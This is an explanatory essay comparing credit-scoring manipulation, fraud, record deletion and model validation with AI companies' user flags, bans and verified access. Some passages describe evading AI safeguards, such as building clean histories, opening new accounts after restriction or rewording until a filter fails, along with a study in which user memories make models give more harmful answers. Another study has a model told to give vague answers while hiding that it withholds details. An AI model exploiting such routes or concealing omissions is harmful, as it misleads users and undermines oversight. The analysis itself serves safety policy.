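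A European user who suspects that ChatGPT has a mistaken safety summary about them can ask OpenAI for a copy of their personal data without first confirming the suspicion. The company normally has one month to respond. It might argue that releasing the summary would expose its safeguards, but after the Dun & Bradstreet ruling it can't expect a regulator to accept that claim without checking it.

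## People who adapt to the score

Explaining a score helps honest applicants fix problems, but everyone else also learns what to change. Strategic adaptation, which means changing one's behaviour to get a better score, can ruin a score that worked well until people knew about it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that learns that pupils from homes with many books do well. If the school admits pupils on that basis, parents can fill the attic with books nobody reads.

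Their model is a game in which the lender publishes its rule and each applicant then decides whether to change the facts it uses. Let x be an applicant's true characteristics, x′ the ones they show the lender, c(x, x′) the cost of getting from one to the other, and v the value of being accepted. An applicant whom the rule would reject makes the cheapest change that gets them accepted, provided that

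c(x, x′) < v

The lender chooses its rule before applicants respond to it, so it can allow for their response. Suppose 3,000 people apply to the lender with the 653-point cut-off. Of these, 1,000 have true scores spread evenly between 623 and 652, another 1,000 have true scores between 653 and 682, and the rest have higher ones. Approval is worth $300 to each applicant. Applicants can artificially raise their scores for just under $10 a point, so nobody buys more than 30 points, and only 40% are willing to buy any.

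With a cut-off of 653, 400 people from the riskiest group buy enough points to qualify. Raising the cut-off to 683 stops all of them, since even someone who starts at 652 would need 31 more points. But it also shuts out 600 people who score between 653 and 682 and won't manipulate their scores.

| Cut-off | Too risky, but approved | Safe enough, but refused | Cost to the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
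| 653 | 400 | 0 | 135 |
| 668 | 200 | 300 | 71 |
| 683 | 0 | 600 | 147 |

The last column shows how much worse the lender does than if it knew everyone's true score. The unit is the cost of turning away one good customer, and a default costs five times as much, as in the German credit data. The lender does best at 668, where it tolerates some manipulation.

The applicants would prefer a cutoff of 653. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) measure a rule's "social burden", the average amount deserving people would have to spend to be accepted. In the example, it is zero at 653, about $20 at 668 and about $78 at 683. They prove, under fairly general assumptions, that if a lender becomes more accurate by tightening its rule against manipulation, the social burden always rises. The lender has a record of its bad loans but not of what honest people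 spent or gave up.

Some people also find it harder to raise their scores. If each point costs certain applicants $20, they can afford only 15. At a cut-off of 683, someone with a true score of 660 can get in at $10 a point but not at $20. The lender can't correct for this by looking at the scores, because a displayed 683 could come from a true score of 653 or 668. Hardt and colleagues had shown that, for certain kinds of cost, a lender can get close to the best possible accuracy. According to *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018), that result doesn't hold when groups face different costs.

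### Gaming and real improvement

An applicant who pays off a credit card to get a better score may also become less likely to default. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) examines when a rule can reward this kind of effort instead of tricks that only raise the score.

In their example, a student has limited time and a grade that depends on a test and homework. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each, while an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test alone and an hour of copying answers adds 3 points to the homework alone. To match an hour of studying, the student would need 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total. So studying is the better use of time if the teacher counts both marks equally, even though it raises each mark more slowly. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, the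 student would need only 24 minutes of each, or 48 minutes in total, and no weighting of the marks would make studying the best choice for someone who cared only about the grade.

A score is harder to game if it counts several facts that change together when someone really improves, but that tricks change one at a time. People near the cut-off may still be tempted to game it. In the model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), they choose easy manipulation that might fail over harder improvement that is sure to work.

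A score can also discourage people from doing things that are good for them. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's concern that families may avoid food stamps and public housing if a child-welfare model treats using them as a sign of risk. Similarly, a ChatGPT user who learns that OpenAI keeps notes on conversations about suicide might stop mentioning suicidal thoughts. OpenAI would then see fewer warning signs, although the user would be in as much danger as before.

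### Borrowed histories and mortgage cut-offs

American cardholders can add someone to their account as an authorised user, who may spend on the card but doesn't owe the debt. The card's history then usually appears in that person's credit file. Parents do this to help their children, but by 2007 companies were also selling places on strangers' accounts.

The toy scorecard from the first section shows why people would pay for this. The applicant with 620 points has a nearly full card and a five-year-old account. Adding a stranger's 12-year-old card with a large unused limit would improve both measures and raise the score to 680. The odds of repayment would appear to be 9.4 to 1 but would still be 2.35 to 1.

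FICO announced in 2007 that its next score would ignore authorised-user accounts, but the following year it decided to keep counting them and try to detect the purchased ones. Ignoring all authorised-user accounts would have stopped the trade, but many husbands and wives would have lost a history they had helped to build. Federal rules require lenders that use credit histories to consider accounts that spouses share, and Federal Reserve economists found that about a third of people with credit files had at least one authorised-user account.

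Lenders adapt to scores as well. From the mid-1990s, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac advised mortgage lenders to be cautious about borrowers with scores below 620. In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and Vig (2010) studied subprime mortgages that lenders had sold on to investors. Among loans with little proof of income, there were about twice as many just above 620 as just below. The loans just above 620 defaulted 10% to 25% more often, even though borrowers with higher scores should default slightly less often. Keys and colleagues argue that these loans were easier to sell to investors, who would bear the losses from default, so lenders checked the borrowers less carefully.

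Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, dispute this. They think lenders checked people below 620 more carefully because the guidelines said so, whether or not they planned to sell the loan. In some of their data, defaults jump at 620 although the share of loans sold does not. This is a good reason to doubt that the jump in defaults shows how selling loans affected lenders' standards. But on either account, lenders looked less closely at borrowers just above the cut-off, where one would expect the most manipulation. An AI company could make the same mistake if its reviewers checked verified accounts less carefully.

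*The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) examines how changes in lenders' behavior can make default models less accurate. Suppose two borrowers have the same score, but one is about to lose a job. A lender that keeps its loans may find this out and refuse that borrower, but a lender that sells them to investors who see only the score has less reason to ask. If lenders stop asking, more of the loans at that score default, even though the pool of applicants hasn't changed.

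Rajan and colleagues studied subprime mortgages from 1997 to 2006 and found that lenders increasingly set interest rates using only the facts they reported to investors. A model fitted to loans from the early years, when lenders sold fewer of them to investors, predicted too few defaults on later loans. Its errors were largest for borrowers whose unreported facts mattered most.

### An experiment with phone users in Kenya

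Kenyan lenders often use people's phone activity to decide how much to lend them. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested how easily people could manipulate such a system. They gave 1,557 people in Nairobi an app that recorded their calls, texts and other activity. In some weeks the app paid them for a particular behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call.

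The researchers assumed that the cost of changing a behaviour grows with the square of the change:

cost = ½ × C × (change)²

Each extra unit of change then costs about C times the change so far. People stop when this equals the reward per unit, so they change their behaviour by the reward divided by C. In US cents, C was about 0.03 for texts sent, 0.48 for calls made and 6.04 for the number of different people who texted the participant. A reward of one cent per text or call would produce roughly 30 extra texts or two extra calls a week, but getting one extra person to text would take a reward of about six cents.

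They used these estimates to build decision rules that relied less on behaviour that is easy to fake. In the last stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to people who could get it to classify them as, for example, having a high income. Some participants saw the exact formula and a calculator that showed what each change would earn. Revealing the formula reduced the performance of standard rules by 23%, but that of the new rules by only 9.3%.

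This suggests that a lender could explain its score fully without making it useless. But the experiment involved no loans, and the phone data explained less than 3% of the differences in income even when nobody had a reason to manipulate it. Participants also had only a week to respond to each offer. Björkegren and colleagues mention a 2015 Bloomberg report about a fraudster who spent months studying a lender's decisions with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in one day.

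Most lenders can't pay customers to fake their information as a test. *Microfoundation Inference for Strategic Prediction* (Bracale, Somerstep and colleagues, 2025) instead compares people's data from before and after a model came into use to estimate how hard each change is to make. An AI company could make a similar comparison when it introduces a new filter. The estimates have to be fairly good, because Bracale and colleagues show that a rule built on wrong ones can do worse than predicting the same outcome for everybody.

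### Good records built to be spent

In a bust-out, someone borrows and repays reliably until lenders raise their credit limits, then borrows as much as they can and disappears. Some fraudsters do this with a synthetic identity, which combines real details, such as a child's Social Security number, with an invented name. A 2019 Federal Reserve paper on synthetic identity fraud cites an estimate that this type of fraud cost American lenders $6 billion in 2016, with an average loss of around $15,000 per account.

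A credit score is badly suited to stopping this because the fraudster's payment history is real. The model predicts that people who have paid on time for two years will keep paying, which is usually right but fails for someone planning a theft. After 18 months of prompt payments, a fraudster's loan would meet Sinay and colleagues' definition of a good loan. Since the borrower doesn't exist, nobody complains of identity theft, so the lender may record an ordinary default and never learn that it was fraud.

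Suppose building a record that earns a $15,000 limit costs a fraudster $2,000 in interest, fees and time. Even if the lender catches 80% of fraudsters before they take any money, the average gain per attempt is $3,000, so the scheme is still profitable. If the lender caps new customers at $8,000, the average gain falls to $1,600 and the scheme loses money. Honest new customers, however, have to wait longer for a higher limit.

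### Trust that users can buy, borrow or steal

An assistant that relaxed its rules after months of good behaviour would be vulnerable to the same scheme. The access programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic have described mostly avoid this by requiring proof of identity before loosening the rules, so a clean record alone gains a user little. But if reviewers treat a long clean history as evidence of good intentions, an attacker still has a reason to build one.

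The attacker may not even have to, because people can sell an account or share it with a colleague, and thieves can take one over. In the earlier example, a company verified 600 defenders and mistakenly let in six attackers, so the risk in that group was about 1%. If thieves stole 25 of the defenders' accounts, attackers would control 31 of the 606 accounts, or 5.1%. This is just above the example's 5% cut-off, so the company would again do less harm by refusing everyone.

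Bad records are even easier to escape if a new account starts clean. A penalty attached to an account can't hurt a user more than replacing the account would. The malicious user in the section on feedback loops averages three flags a week under the normal filter and would enter strict mode after about 12 days. By opening a new account each time that happened, they would hardly ever face the strict filter, while the harmless student, who has no reason to hide and wants to keep old conversations, spends 47% of weeks in strict mode.

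The company could start every new account in strict mode, but then a newcomer like this student would have to wait 11 weeks on average to leave it. It could also try to link a banned user's accounts. That makes it harder to replace a banned account, but it may implicate someone who shares a computer with the banned user.

### When harmless memories make a model more compliant

A model may also become more permissive even if nobody designed it to reward a good record. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo et al., January 2026) tested how memories of ordinary conversations affect an assistant's answers to harmful requests. The memories came from chats with ten invented users about topics such as hobbies, work and plans. The researchers compared five models with and without these memories, using five memory systems that each retrieved three memories per request. An automatic judge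 decided whether each answer gave practical help with something harmful.

| Model | Harmful answers without memories | With memories, depending on the system |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% to 29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8% to 29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9% to 24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0% to 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% to 30.9% |

The rate rose with every model and memory system, by 16% to 244% in relative terms. In one example, a model that knew the user liked hiking mistook a dangerous request for a question about campfires. Guo and colleagues call this "intent legitimation". When they added more conversations about one theme, such as money trouble, to GPT-4o's memories, harmful answers increased mainly for requests on related subjects. This suggests that the content of the memories matters, and that the models weren't just distracted by extra text.

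These models are now fairly old. Guo and colleagues also found that an extra check for signs that memories are making a harmful request seem legitimate reduced the problem considerably. Still, the result should be weighed against Yildirim's study, in which personal details made some models refuse more. With information about the user, DeepSeek 3.2 refused more harmful tasks in Yildirim's tests but gave more harmful answers in Guo's. The tasks were different, so the studies don't contradict each other, but a company can't assume that knowing more about the user will make its model more careful or less careful.

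A user might deliberately build up a misleading history, much as a fraudster builds a credit record. Guo and colleagues' tests don't show how well that would work, because nobody in them was trying to deceive the model. A company can reduce the risk by checking each dangerous request both with and without the memories, and by letting harmless memories change the tone of an answer but not whether the model answers. Some professionals would then have to explain themselves again or apply for verified access.

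### Who pays for the defences

A company can rely on signals that honest people can provide easily but that are more trouble for attackers to fake than they are worth. A security firm can get a client reference in an afternoon, but an attacker would have to invent a client and could be caught if someone phoned to check. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, an earlier version of the Kenyan study, point out that strategic behaviour can even make predictions more accurate when the people a rule is meant to accept can adapt to it more easily than others can. But much of the burden of this defence falls on new firms and freelancers, who may have no clients yet.

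Verifying identity makes it harder for people to start again after a ban, because each person has only one face and few passports. It can also stop synthetic identities if the check compares a live person with a genuine document. It doesn't stop a real person from renting out their identity. Honest users give up some privacy, and people without accepted documents may lose access.

A hardware security key helps prevent account theft. The secret that proves the user's identity stays on the key and can't be copied to another device, so a stolen password isn't enough to get in. According to an OpenAI help page, individuals in its Trusted Access programme need a paid plan and at least one physical key, and existing users had until October 1, 2026 to comply. If keys had prevented the 25 thefts in the example, the company could have kept helping its verified defenders. But a key can't stop its owner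 from lending it to someone or misusing the access themselves.

Users bear most of the burden of this too. They have to buy a key that meets OpenAI's requirements, and a passkey saved on a phone doesn't count. Someone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently, because OpenAI's support staff can't bypass the protection. The programme also isn't available in every region. When OpenAI discovered a technical error in its verification process, it apologised, but it removed access from the affected individual users, who had done nothing wrong, and told them to apply again with no guarantee of approval.

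### Secrecy and explanation

The company has very little to lose by keeping the rules secret. The same OpenAI help page says that support staff can't give details about the checks behind a refused verification. American lenders, by contrast, have to give reasons, usually as reason codes.

Secrecy does provide some protection. Björkegren and colleagues cite Colombia, where local officials learned the formula that decided who qualified for social programmes. The manipulation that followed was worth about 7% of the national health and social security budget. But Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy isn't a robust defence, since rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that it favours insiders who know how the system works. The fraudster with 30 SIM cards had time to study the lender's decisions, while an ordinary borrower who applies once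 has to guess.

How much a company should explain depends on what people can do with the information. If a lender tells applicants to use less of their credit limit, many will pay down their debts and become safer borrowers. If a bank reveals that it blocks purchases made on two continents within an hour, honest cardholders won't change what they do, but thieves will wait longer between purchases. An assistant's exact thresholds are more like the bank's rule. But users can correct a wrong age or note in the company's records without learning any thresholds, and this makes the records more accurate.

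The same test helps with the objection that telling users about a restriction would benefit attackers. The malicious user would learn from a notice when to open a new account, but would soon find out from the refusals anyway. If that normally took a day, a notice would save one day of failed requests for every 12 days of use. The student would gain much more, since a notice with a right to review would remove most of the time in strict mode. Someone with many accounts could also estimate the threshold by comparing when the notices arrived. The company could make that estimate less accurate by delaying each notice by a random few days, but the student would then wait longer too.

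The objection is much stronger when the company suspects a serious crime. A notice could prompt someone to destroy evidence or speed up an attack, which is why a bank is not allowed to tell customers that it has reported them. The company could reasonably delay the notice until the investigation is over. But few users who trigger a cybersecurity filter are likely to be under investigation, and the company can notify the rest.

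## What a score triggers and how long it lasts

If a bank wrongly suspects fraud and texts the customer, the mistake costs the customer a few seconds. If the bank closes the account, the same mistake could leave them unable to pay the rent. A false positive rate therefore doesn't show how much a scoring system hurts innocent people. For each person wrongly flagged, the harm is roughly:

harm = loss per day × number of days + harm from other uses of the record

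A company can reduce this harm even if it can't make its detector any more accurate.

### Asking for proof instead of refusing

A step-up check keeps the daily loss small. In the European Union, someone who pays online normally has to prove their identity in two ways, such as with a password and a code sent to their phone. This is a nuisance, so banks may skip it for payments that look safe. EU rules published on EUR-Lex let a bank skip the check for online payments of up to €30, provided that the unchecked payments since the last check total no more than €100 or number no more than five.

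For larger payments, the bank must combine the customer's spending history, location and other facts into a risk score. It can't skip the check if it finds malware, an unusual device or a known fraud pattern. The largest payment it can exempt depends on its own recent fraud rate:

| Largest exempt payment | Highest fraud rate allowed for cards | Highest fraud rate allowed for bank transfers |
|---|---|---|
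| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The fraud rate for a type of remote payment is the value of fraudulent payments over 90 days divided by the value of all payments of that type. It includes payments that the bank checked and frauds where the bank got the money back.

Suppose a bank handles €1 billion of online card payments in a quarter and €500,000 of that is fraud. Its fraud rate is 0.05%, so it can exempt low-risk payments of up to €250. If fraud rises to €700,000 a quarter, or 0.07%, and stays there for two quarters, the bank must go back to checking payments between €100 and €250. It can exempt those payments again after one quarter at or below 0.06%, once it has shown the regulator its figures.

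This gives banks a good reason to score payments accurately, because customers dislike the checks. But the fraud rate counts only frauds that got through, so a bank that checked every payment could easily stay under the limit, however many honest customers it annoyed. That is tolerable when a false positive delays someone by half a minute. A similar rule for an AI company that suspends accounts should limit false positives instead. It might allow automatic suspensions only while random audits showed that fewer than, say, 5% of them were mistakes.

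Step-up checks also miss fraud in which criminals trick customers into making the payment themselves, because the real customer passes the check. According to the EU's banking regulator (EBA, 2025), more criminals now use this method, though strong authentication still works against the kinds of fraud it was designed to stop. Total payment fraud rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, but stayed at about 0.002% of the value of all payments.

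The EU is replacing the directive behind these rules. The Council, which represents national governments, adopted its position on the new legislation on October 29, 2026, but *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) notes that Parliament still had to vote on it.

### Returning the money during an investigation

Some decisions take weeks to check, and someone has to go without the money in the meantime. American law mostly puts this burden on the bank when a customer reports an unauthorised debit-card payment or electronic transfer. Benton (2025), in *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E*, sets out the timetable:

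| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Customer reports the error | 60 days after the bank sends the statement that shows it |
| Bank finishes investigating | 10 business days, or 20 for a new account |
| Bank finishes if it has returned the money provisionally | 45 days, or 90 for new accounts, foreign transfers and debit-card purchases in shops |
| Bank corrects an error it has confirmed | One business day |
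| Bank reports the result | Three business days after finishing |

Suppose a thief spends $600 in a shop with someone's debit card. The bank can take up to 90 days to investigate, but only if it puts the money back within ten business days. It may hold back up to $50 if it has good reason to think the payment was unauthorised, which leaves the customer at least $550 to spend during the investigation. The bank has to prove that the customer authorised the payment, and it can't wait for a police report before investigating.

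If the bank concludes there was no error, it can take back the provisional credit. It must explain its findings in writing and tell the customer they can ask for the documents it relied on. For five business days after it notifies the customer, it must also honour cheques and scheduled payments that the credit would have covered, without charging overdraft fees.

Ten business days is still a long time for someone whose rent is due, and banks don't always follow the rules. Examiners have found banks that returned the money late, left out the interest or never gave provisional credit, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Under Regulation E*.

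An AI company could do something similar for a suspended user if its review took longer than ten business days. It shouldn't restore full access, because it can't take back a dangerous answer as a bank can take back $550, but it could restore the access it gives new users. This would add little risk, because a malicious user could probably get the same access by opening a new account. An honest user would get back their old conversations and help with everyday work. The company could exclude accounts that spammers had created in bulk.

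### Limits on bad credit records

The Fair Credit Reporting Act limits how long a credit agency can report negative information. Bankruptcies must come off after ten years and most other negative items after seven. The agencies voluntarily apply the seven-year limit to Chapter 13 bankruptcies, in which people repay part of their debts over three to five years. *Bad Credit, No Problem?* (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2019) lists limits elsewhere of three years for most negative items in Sweden, six in Britain and Canada, and 15 in Brazil.

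The American limits apply to credit agencies, not to a lender's own files. Musto (2004), in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, points out that a card company could apparently still refuse someone over a 12-year-old bankruptcy if the company itself had lost money in it. An AI company is in the same position because it collects most of its user records itself.

The law also restricts what people can use a credit report for. For marketing, a card company can get the files of people who haven't applied for a card only if it makes a firm offer of credit to those who meet its criteria, and consumers can opt out. Employers can use credit reports too, although 11 states had passed laws restricting this by the time Dobbie and colleagues wrote.

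Their results give a good reason for treating lenders and employers differently, because a past bankruptcy is useful information for a lender but almost no use to an employer. They looked at people whose bankruptcies had recently disappeared from their files, so new lenders and employers couldn't see them. These people were 5.2 percentage points more likely than others with similar credit scores to fall behind on a credit card within three years, from a base of 19.3%. But among workers in the same industry with similar starting wages, a hidden bankruptcy made almost no difference to whether someone was still employed three years later.

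OpenAI limits the purpose of its safety summaries in this way, and ChatGPT is supposed to use them only for serious safety concerns. Its blocks for suspicious biology or chemistry requests are much broader. According to OpenAI's developer guide, a blocked safety identifier loses all access to its models, so a mistake about one biology question can also stop a student from getting help with a history essay.

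### What happens when records disappear

Removing a bad record helps the person it describes. Dobbie and colleagues compared people who had filed for Chapter 13 bankruptcy, which stays on file for seven years, with people who had filed for Chapter 7, which stays for ten. The two groups' borrowing followed the same trend until the seventh year. When the Chapter 13 records disappeared, that group's credit scores rose by nine points, and within three years their credit limits were $1,328 higher, an increase of about 50%.

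Employment and earnings hardly changed. The results rule out increases of more than 0.4 percentage points in employment or 0.4% in earnings. In Sweden, however, *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information* (Bos, Breza and Liberman, 2016) found that removing records of default earlier made people more likely to have a job and raised their incomes. Dobbie and colleagues suggest that the results differ because falling behind on debts is much rarer in Sweden, so a bad record looks worse there.

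Lenders may lose useful information when bankruptcy records are deleted. Musto followed Americans whose bankruptcies were removed from their credit reports after ten years. Those with the best scores beforehand overtook 19% of the population in credit score on average and got $1,800 more in credit limits. But over the next couple of years, this group ended up with lower scores and more late payments than their initial scores had predicted. Dobbie and colleagues found no such decline over three years, so it is unclear how often the extra credit leads to financial trouble.

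Deleting records can also hurt other borrowers, as Chile found. In February 2012, Chile required credit bureaus to stop reporting existing defaults for everyone who owed less than 2.5 million pesos (about $5,000) in unpaid debts, which cleared the records of 21% of adults. In *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2019) trained one model to predict default with the deleted records and another without them, to see whose estimated risk would change.

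People whose estimated risk fell borrowed 11.8% more after the deletion. Those whose estimated risk rose, mostly people with no defaults who otherwise resembled defaulters, borrowed 6.4% less. The second group was larger, and total borrowing across both groups fell 3.5%. The median interest rate on small loans rose by 5.3 percentage points from 26%, while rates on large loans didn't change. Poorer borrowers cut their borrowing by a larger percentage, so a policy meant to help people in difficulty hurt many others in similar circumstances. Within three years, nearly as many people had a reported default as before.

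The American time limits seem to cost much less than Chile's deletion of defaults. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets*, removing old bankruptcies gives the people who filed them about $19 million a year in benefits on car loans and costs society about $598,000, or three cents per dollar of benefit. The studies measure different things, but a likely reason for the contrast is that Chile deleted recent defaults for a fifth of its adults, while the American records are at least seven years old and concern fewer people.

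AI companies could also hurt other users by deleting too many flags at once. In the example of a service with a million users, only about one in 10,000 unflagged users is malicious. If the company deleted every flag, it could no longer tell these users from the flagged ones, and the average risk across all users would be one in 1,000. The company might then make its normal filter stricter for everybody.

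### How long should a flag count?

A company can avoid this by keeping a flag until the user's later behaviour outweighs it. In the same example, the odds that a newly flagged user is malicious are about 1 to 11. Suppose a malicious user has a 50% chance of another flag in any month, and a harmless user has a 1% chance. Each month without a flag multiplies the odds by 0.50 ÷ 0.99, which roughly halves them. The odds are 1 to 86 after three months without a flag, and about 1 to 1,300 after seven. That is lower than the 1 to 999 for a new user, so the company has no reason to treat this user more strictly than a new one.

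If malicious users are flagged in only 10% of months, a month without a flag is much weaker evidence of good intent, and the same process takes about four years. The right period therefore depends on how often malicious users reoffend. A company could estimate this from confirmed cases, and different kinds of misuse would probably need different periods. Anthropic may keep classifier scores for up to seven years, but it has published no estimate of how long they remain useful.

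An attacker who knew how long a score lasts could wait for it to expire. This is less of a problem for restrictions that last weeks, since an impatient attacker can open a new account anyway. It matters more for verified access, where a new identity is harder to get, and a company could reasonably keep a record of a confirmed attack for many years.

### From a short delay to a permanent block

AI companies already have a range of responses to a suspicious user. The table puts them in rough order of severity.

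| Response | What an innocent user loses | Stated end |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed output | Time, while OpenAI checks the reply | Each delay ends with the check; no date for when the delays stop |
| Partial answer | Details, perhaps without noticing | Ends with that reply |
| Stricter filters or refusals | Answers to some legitimate questions | Anthropic: after a period of few or no violations; OpenAI: none published |
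| Less capable model | Quality, perhaps without noticing | None published |
| Temporary loss of access | Certain models | Seven days for OpenAI's cybersecurity restrictions |
| Permanent block | All models, and possibly saved work | None; OpenAI can't currently unblock an identifier |

Only the seven-day restriction has an end date. Anthropic requires a quiet period before it lifts its enhanced filters, and false flags from those stricter filters could delay it. The seven days in OpenAI's biology and chemistry rules are a warning period, and OpenAI doesn't say when it will restore access afterwards.

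A milder restriction can be worse if it lasts longer. A programmer might rather lose an assistant for a week than spend six months with a model that makes more mistakes. Loss of access is also obvious, so the programmer can use something else. Someone moved to a weaker model without being told may blame a bad answer on how they worded the question, or trust an answer that is wrong. OpenAI could remove much of this harm by showing a short notice whenever it switches someone to a weaker model.

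Partial answers raise the same disclosure problem. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 Americans to imagine having a harmless or malicious reason for a question and rate a chatbot's reply. Each person rated eight replies, for 3,840 ratings in total. The replies answered fully, refused flatly, refused with an explanation, offered related information instead, or gave a partial answer, meaning general information without usable details.

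People liked full answers best. Partial answers came next, lowering ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as flat refusals did. Refusals with an explanation and offers of related information ranked between partial answers and flat refusals. Ratings depended on whether the reply matched people's expectations, and compared with that, playing a harmless or a malicious user had almost no effect.

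This is fairly good evidence that a flat refusal annoys people more than it needs to. But the questions were mild, such as how vaccines work or how to light a fire without matches, and anyone would be annoyed by a refusal to answer them. The participants were playing a role and saw only one reply to each question, so the study doesn't show how someone with a real need would react after weeks of vague answers.

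Zheng and colleagues also told the model that wrote the partial answers to appear cooperative while being deliberately vague, without saying it was holding anything back. Some of the better ratings may come from this concealment. A nurse who gets a vague answer about overdoses may think nothing more specific is known, and so not look elsewhere or ask for a review. The assistant could instead give the general information and say that it has left out the doses. The study didn't test this, and such an answer might score somewhat lower, but the nurse would know to check another source.

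### When a severe response is worth it

The cost-based cut-off from the first section compares restricting someone with doing nothing. A company with several possible responses should instead compare each one with the next best. Suppose the service with a million users has flagged 900 malicious people and 9,990 harmless ones, and can do one of three things:

- **Identity check:** this stops 60% of the harm that the flagged malicious users would do, and costs each harmless person one day of access.
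- **Three-day block with review:** reviewers correctly ban 90% of the malicious users and wrongly ban 1% of the harmless ones. Everyone else gets their access back.
- **Permanent ban for everyone flagged:** this costs each harmless person the equivalent of 100 days.

The numbers in this example are invented. Any ban stops only 90% of a malicious user's harm, because some people come back with new accounts. The table shows the harm prevented minus the harm to harmless users. One unit is one harmless person losing the assistant for a day.

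| Harm each malicious user would do | Identity check | Three-day block with review | Permanent ban for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44,000 | 33,000 | −918,000 |
| 2,000 | 1.07 million | 1.42 million | 0.62 million |
| 20,000 | 10.79 million | 14.54 million | 15.20 million |

Banning everyone does less harm than doing nothing if each malicious user would do more than about 1,200 units of harm, but it does less harm than the block with review only if that figure exceeds about 12,000. Between those thresholds, a company could correctly say that its bans did more good than harm, even though they needlessly hurt thousands of people whom reviewers would have cleared. Above 12,000, the harm done by the 90 malicious users whom reviewers miss outweighs the benefit of clearing nearly 9,900 harmless people.

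A severe and lasting response to a weak signal can be right only if the possible harm is enormous and neither a milder response nor a review would prevent enough of it. If the only reason to block someone is the need to act quickly, the block should last only until there has been time to check.

Even then, the company can often narrow its response. In the earlier pathogen example, refusing everyone is clearly right, although 9,999 in every 10,000 refusals affect harmless people, who mostly lose an answer they can do without. Closing everyone's account would harm those people far more, and would be justified only if an attacker who kept their account could get the answer another way, for example by rewording the question until the filter failed. If the company could reliably block dangerous biology for those accounts, it could keep the block for years and still let people use the assistant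 for everything else.

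## Independent checks on scoring models

A company can match its response to the risk only if it knows how often its flags are wrong, and the team that built the detector may not be the best judge of that. Banks have a routine for getting other people to test a scoring model. The fullest description is in the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7. (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises America's national banks.)

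### How a bank tests a score

The testers, called validators, first review the model's assumptions. They check whether the data resemble the people the bank will score, and they make small changes to the inputs to see how much the score moves. On the toy scorecard from the first section, an applicant with no late payments and a 12-year-old account scores 665 with a card at 89% of its limit, but 635 at 91%. With a cut-off of 653, that small increase in card use turns an approval into a refusal, so a validator would ask whether the risk really jumps at 90%.

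Next they back-test the model, comparing its predictions with outcomes from a period that the builders didn't use. On the scale of Sinay and colleagues, a score of 650 means odds of 4.7 to 1, so about 175 of every 1,000 such loans should go bad. If the model is accurate, the actual number will usually fall between about 150 and 200. If 230 go bad, the model underestimates the risk at that score. Because loans take many months to go bad, the regulators also recommended early-warning measures, which might include the share of borrowers who miss their first payment. Back-testing covers only the loans the bank made, so it can't reveal wrongful refusals.

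Validators also look at overrides, the cases where staff overrule the model. If overrides are common, or usually turn out better than the model's decisions, the model probably needs rebuilding. A successful appeal against an account ban is a kind of override. Anthropic's reversal rate tripled in the first half of 2026, and a bank's validators would have looked into the cause of such a rise.

When a bank adjusts a model, it can score the same past cases with the old and new versions and compare both sets of scores with what happened. But it doesn't know whether applicants rejected under the old model would have repaid. Many lenders therefore run a "champion–challenger" trial, in which they use the existing model (the champion) for most applications and another model (the challenger) for a random share.

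Suppose both models approve the same proportion of applicants, and 5.0% of the champion's 45,000 loans go bad, compared with 4.5% of the challenger's 5,000. That gap could well be luck. If the challenger had approved 20,000 loans with the same result, the evidence would be fairly convincing.

These checks depend on who does the testing. In their 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and OCC call for "effective challenge", which requires the right incentives, competence and influence. An analyst has the wrong incentives if their bonus depends on launching the model, and no influence if managers can ignore them. The agencies also caution that people who use a model are less likely to question results that benefit them. For example, a fraud team that looks good because losses are down has little reason to ask how many honest customers it blocked.

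The regulators were also wary of banks that describe a model as conservative. A bank that makes this claim should define "conservative" and measure how conservative the model is. When OpenAI is unsure of someone's age, it defaults to the teen version, which is conservative only about harm to teenagers.

### An alarm that can miss a doubling

Monitoring for drift means checking whether the people a model scores still resemble the people it learned from. The usual measure is the population stability index (PSI). The bank divides its scores into bands. For each band, *e* is the expected share of people, normally taken from the data used to build the model, and *a* is the actual share now. Then:

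PSI = sum over all bands of (a − e) × ln(a ÷ e)

No term can be negative, because its two factors always have the same sign. By convention, an index below 0.1 means little has changed, 0.1 to 0.25 calls for a closer look, and above 0.25 means a major shift.

Suppose the share of people in the high-risk band grows from 10% to 20%:

| Band | Expected share (e) | Actual share (a) | (a − e) × ln(a ÷ e) |
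|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 10% | 20% | 0.069 |
| Everyone else | 90% | 80% | 0.012 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.081 |

Twice as many people are now in the high-risk band, but the index is still below 0.1. Splitting everyone else into more bands wouldn't change the index if those bands all shrank by the same proportion.

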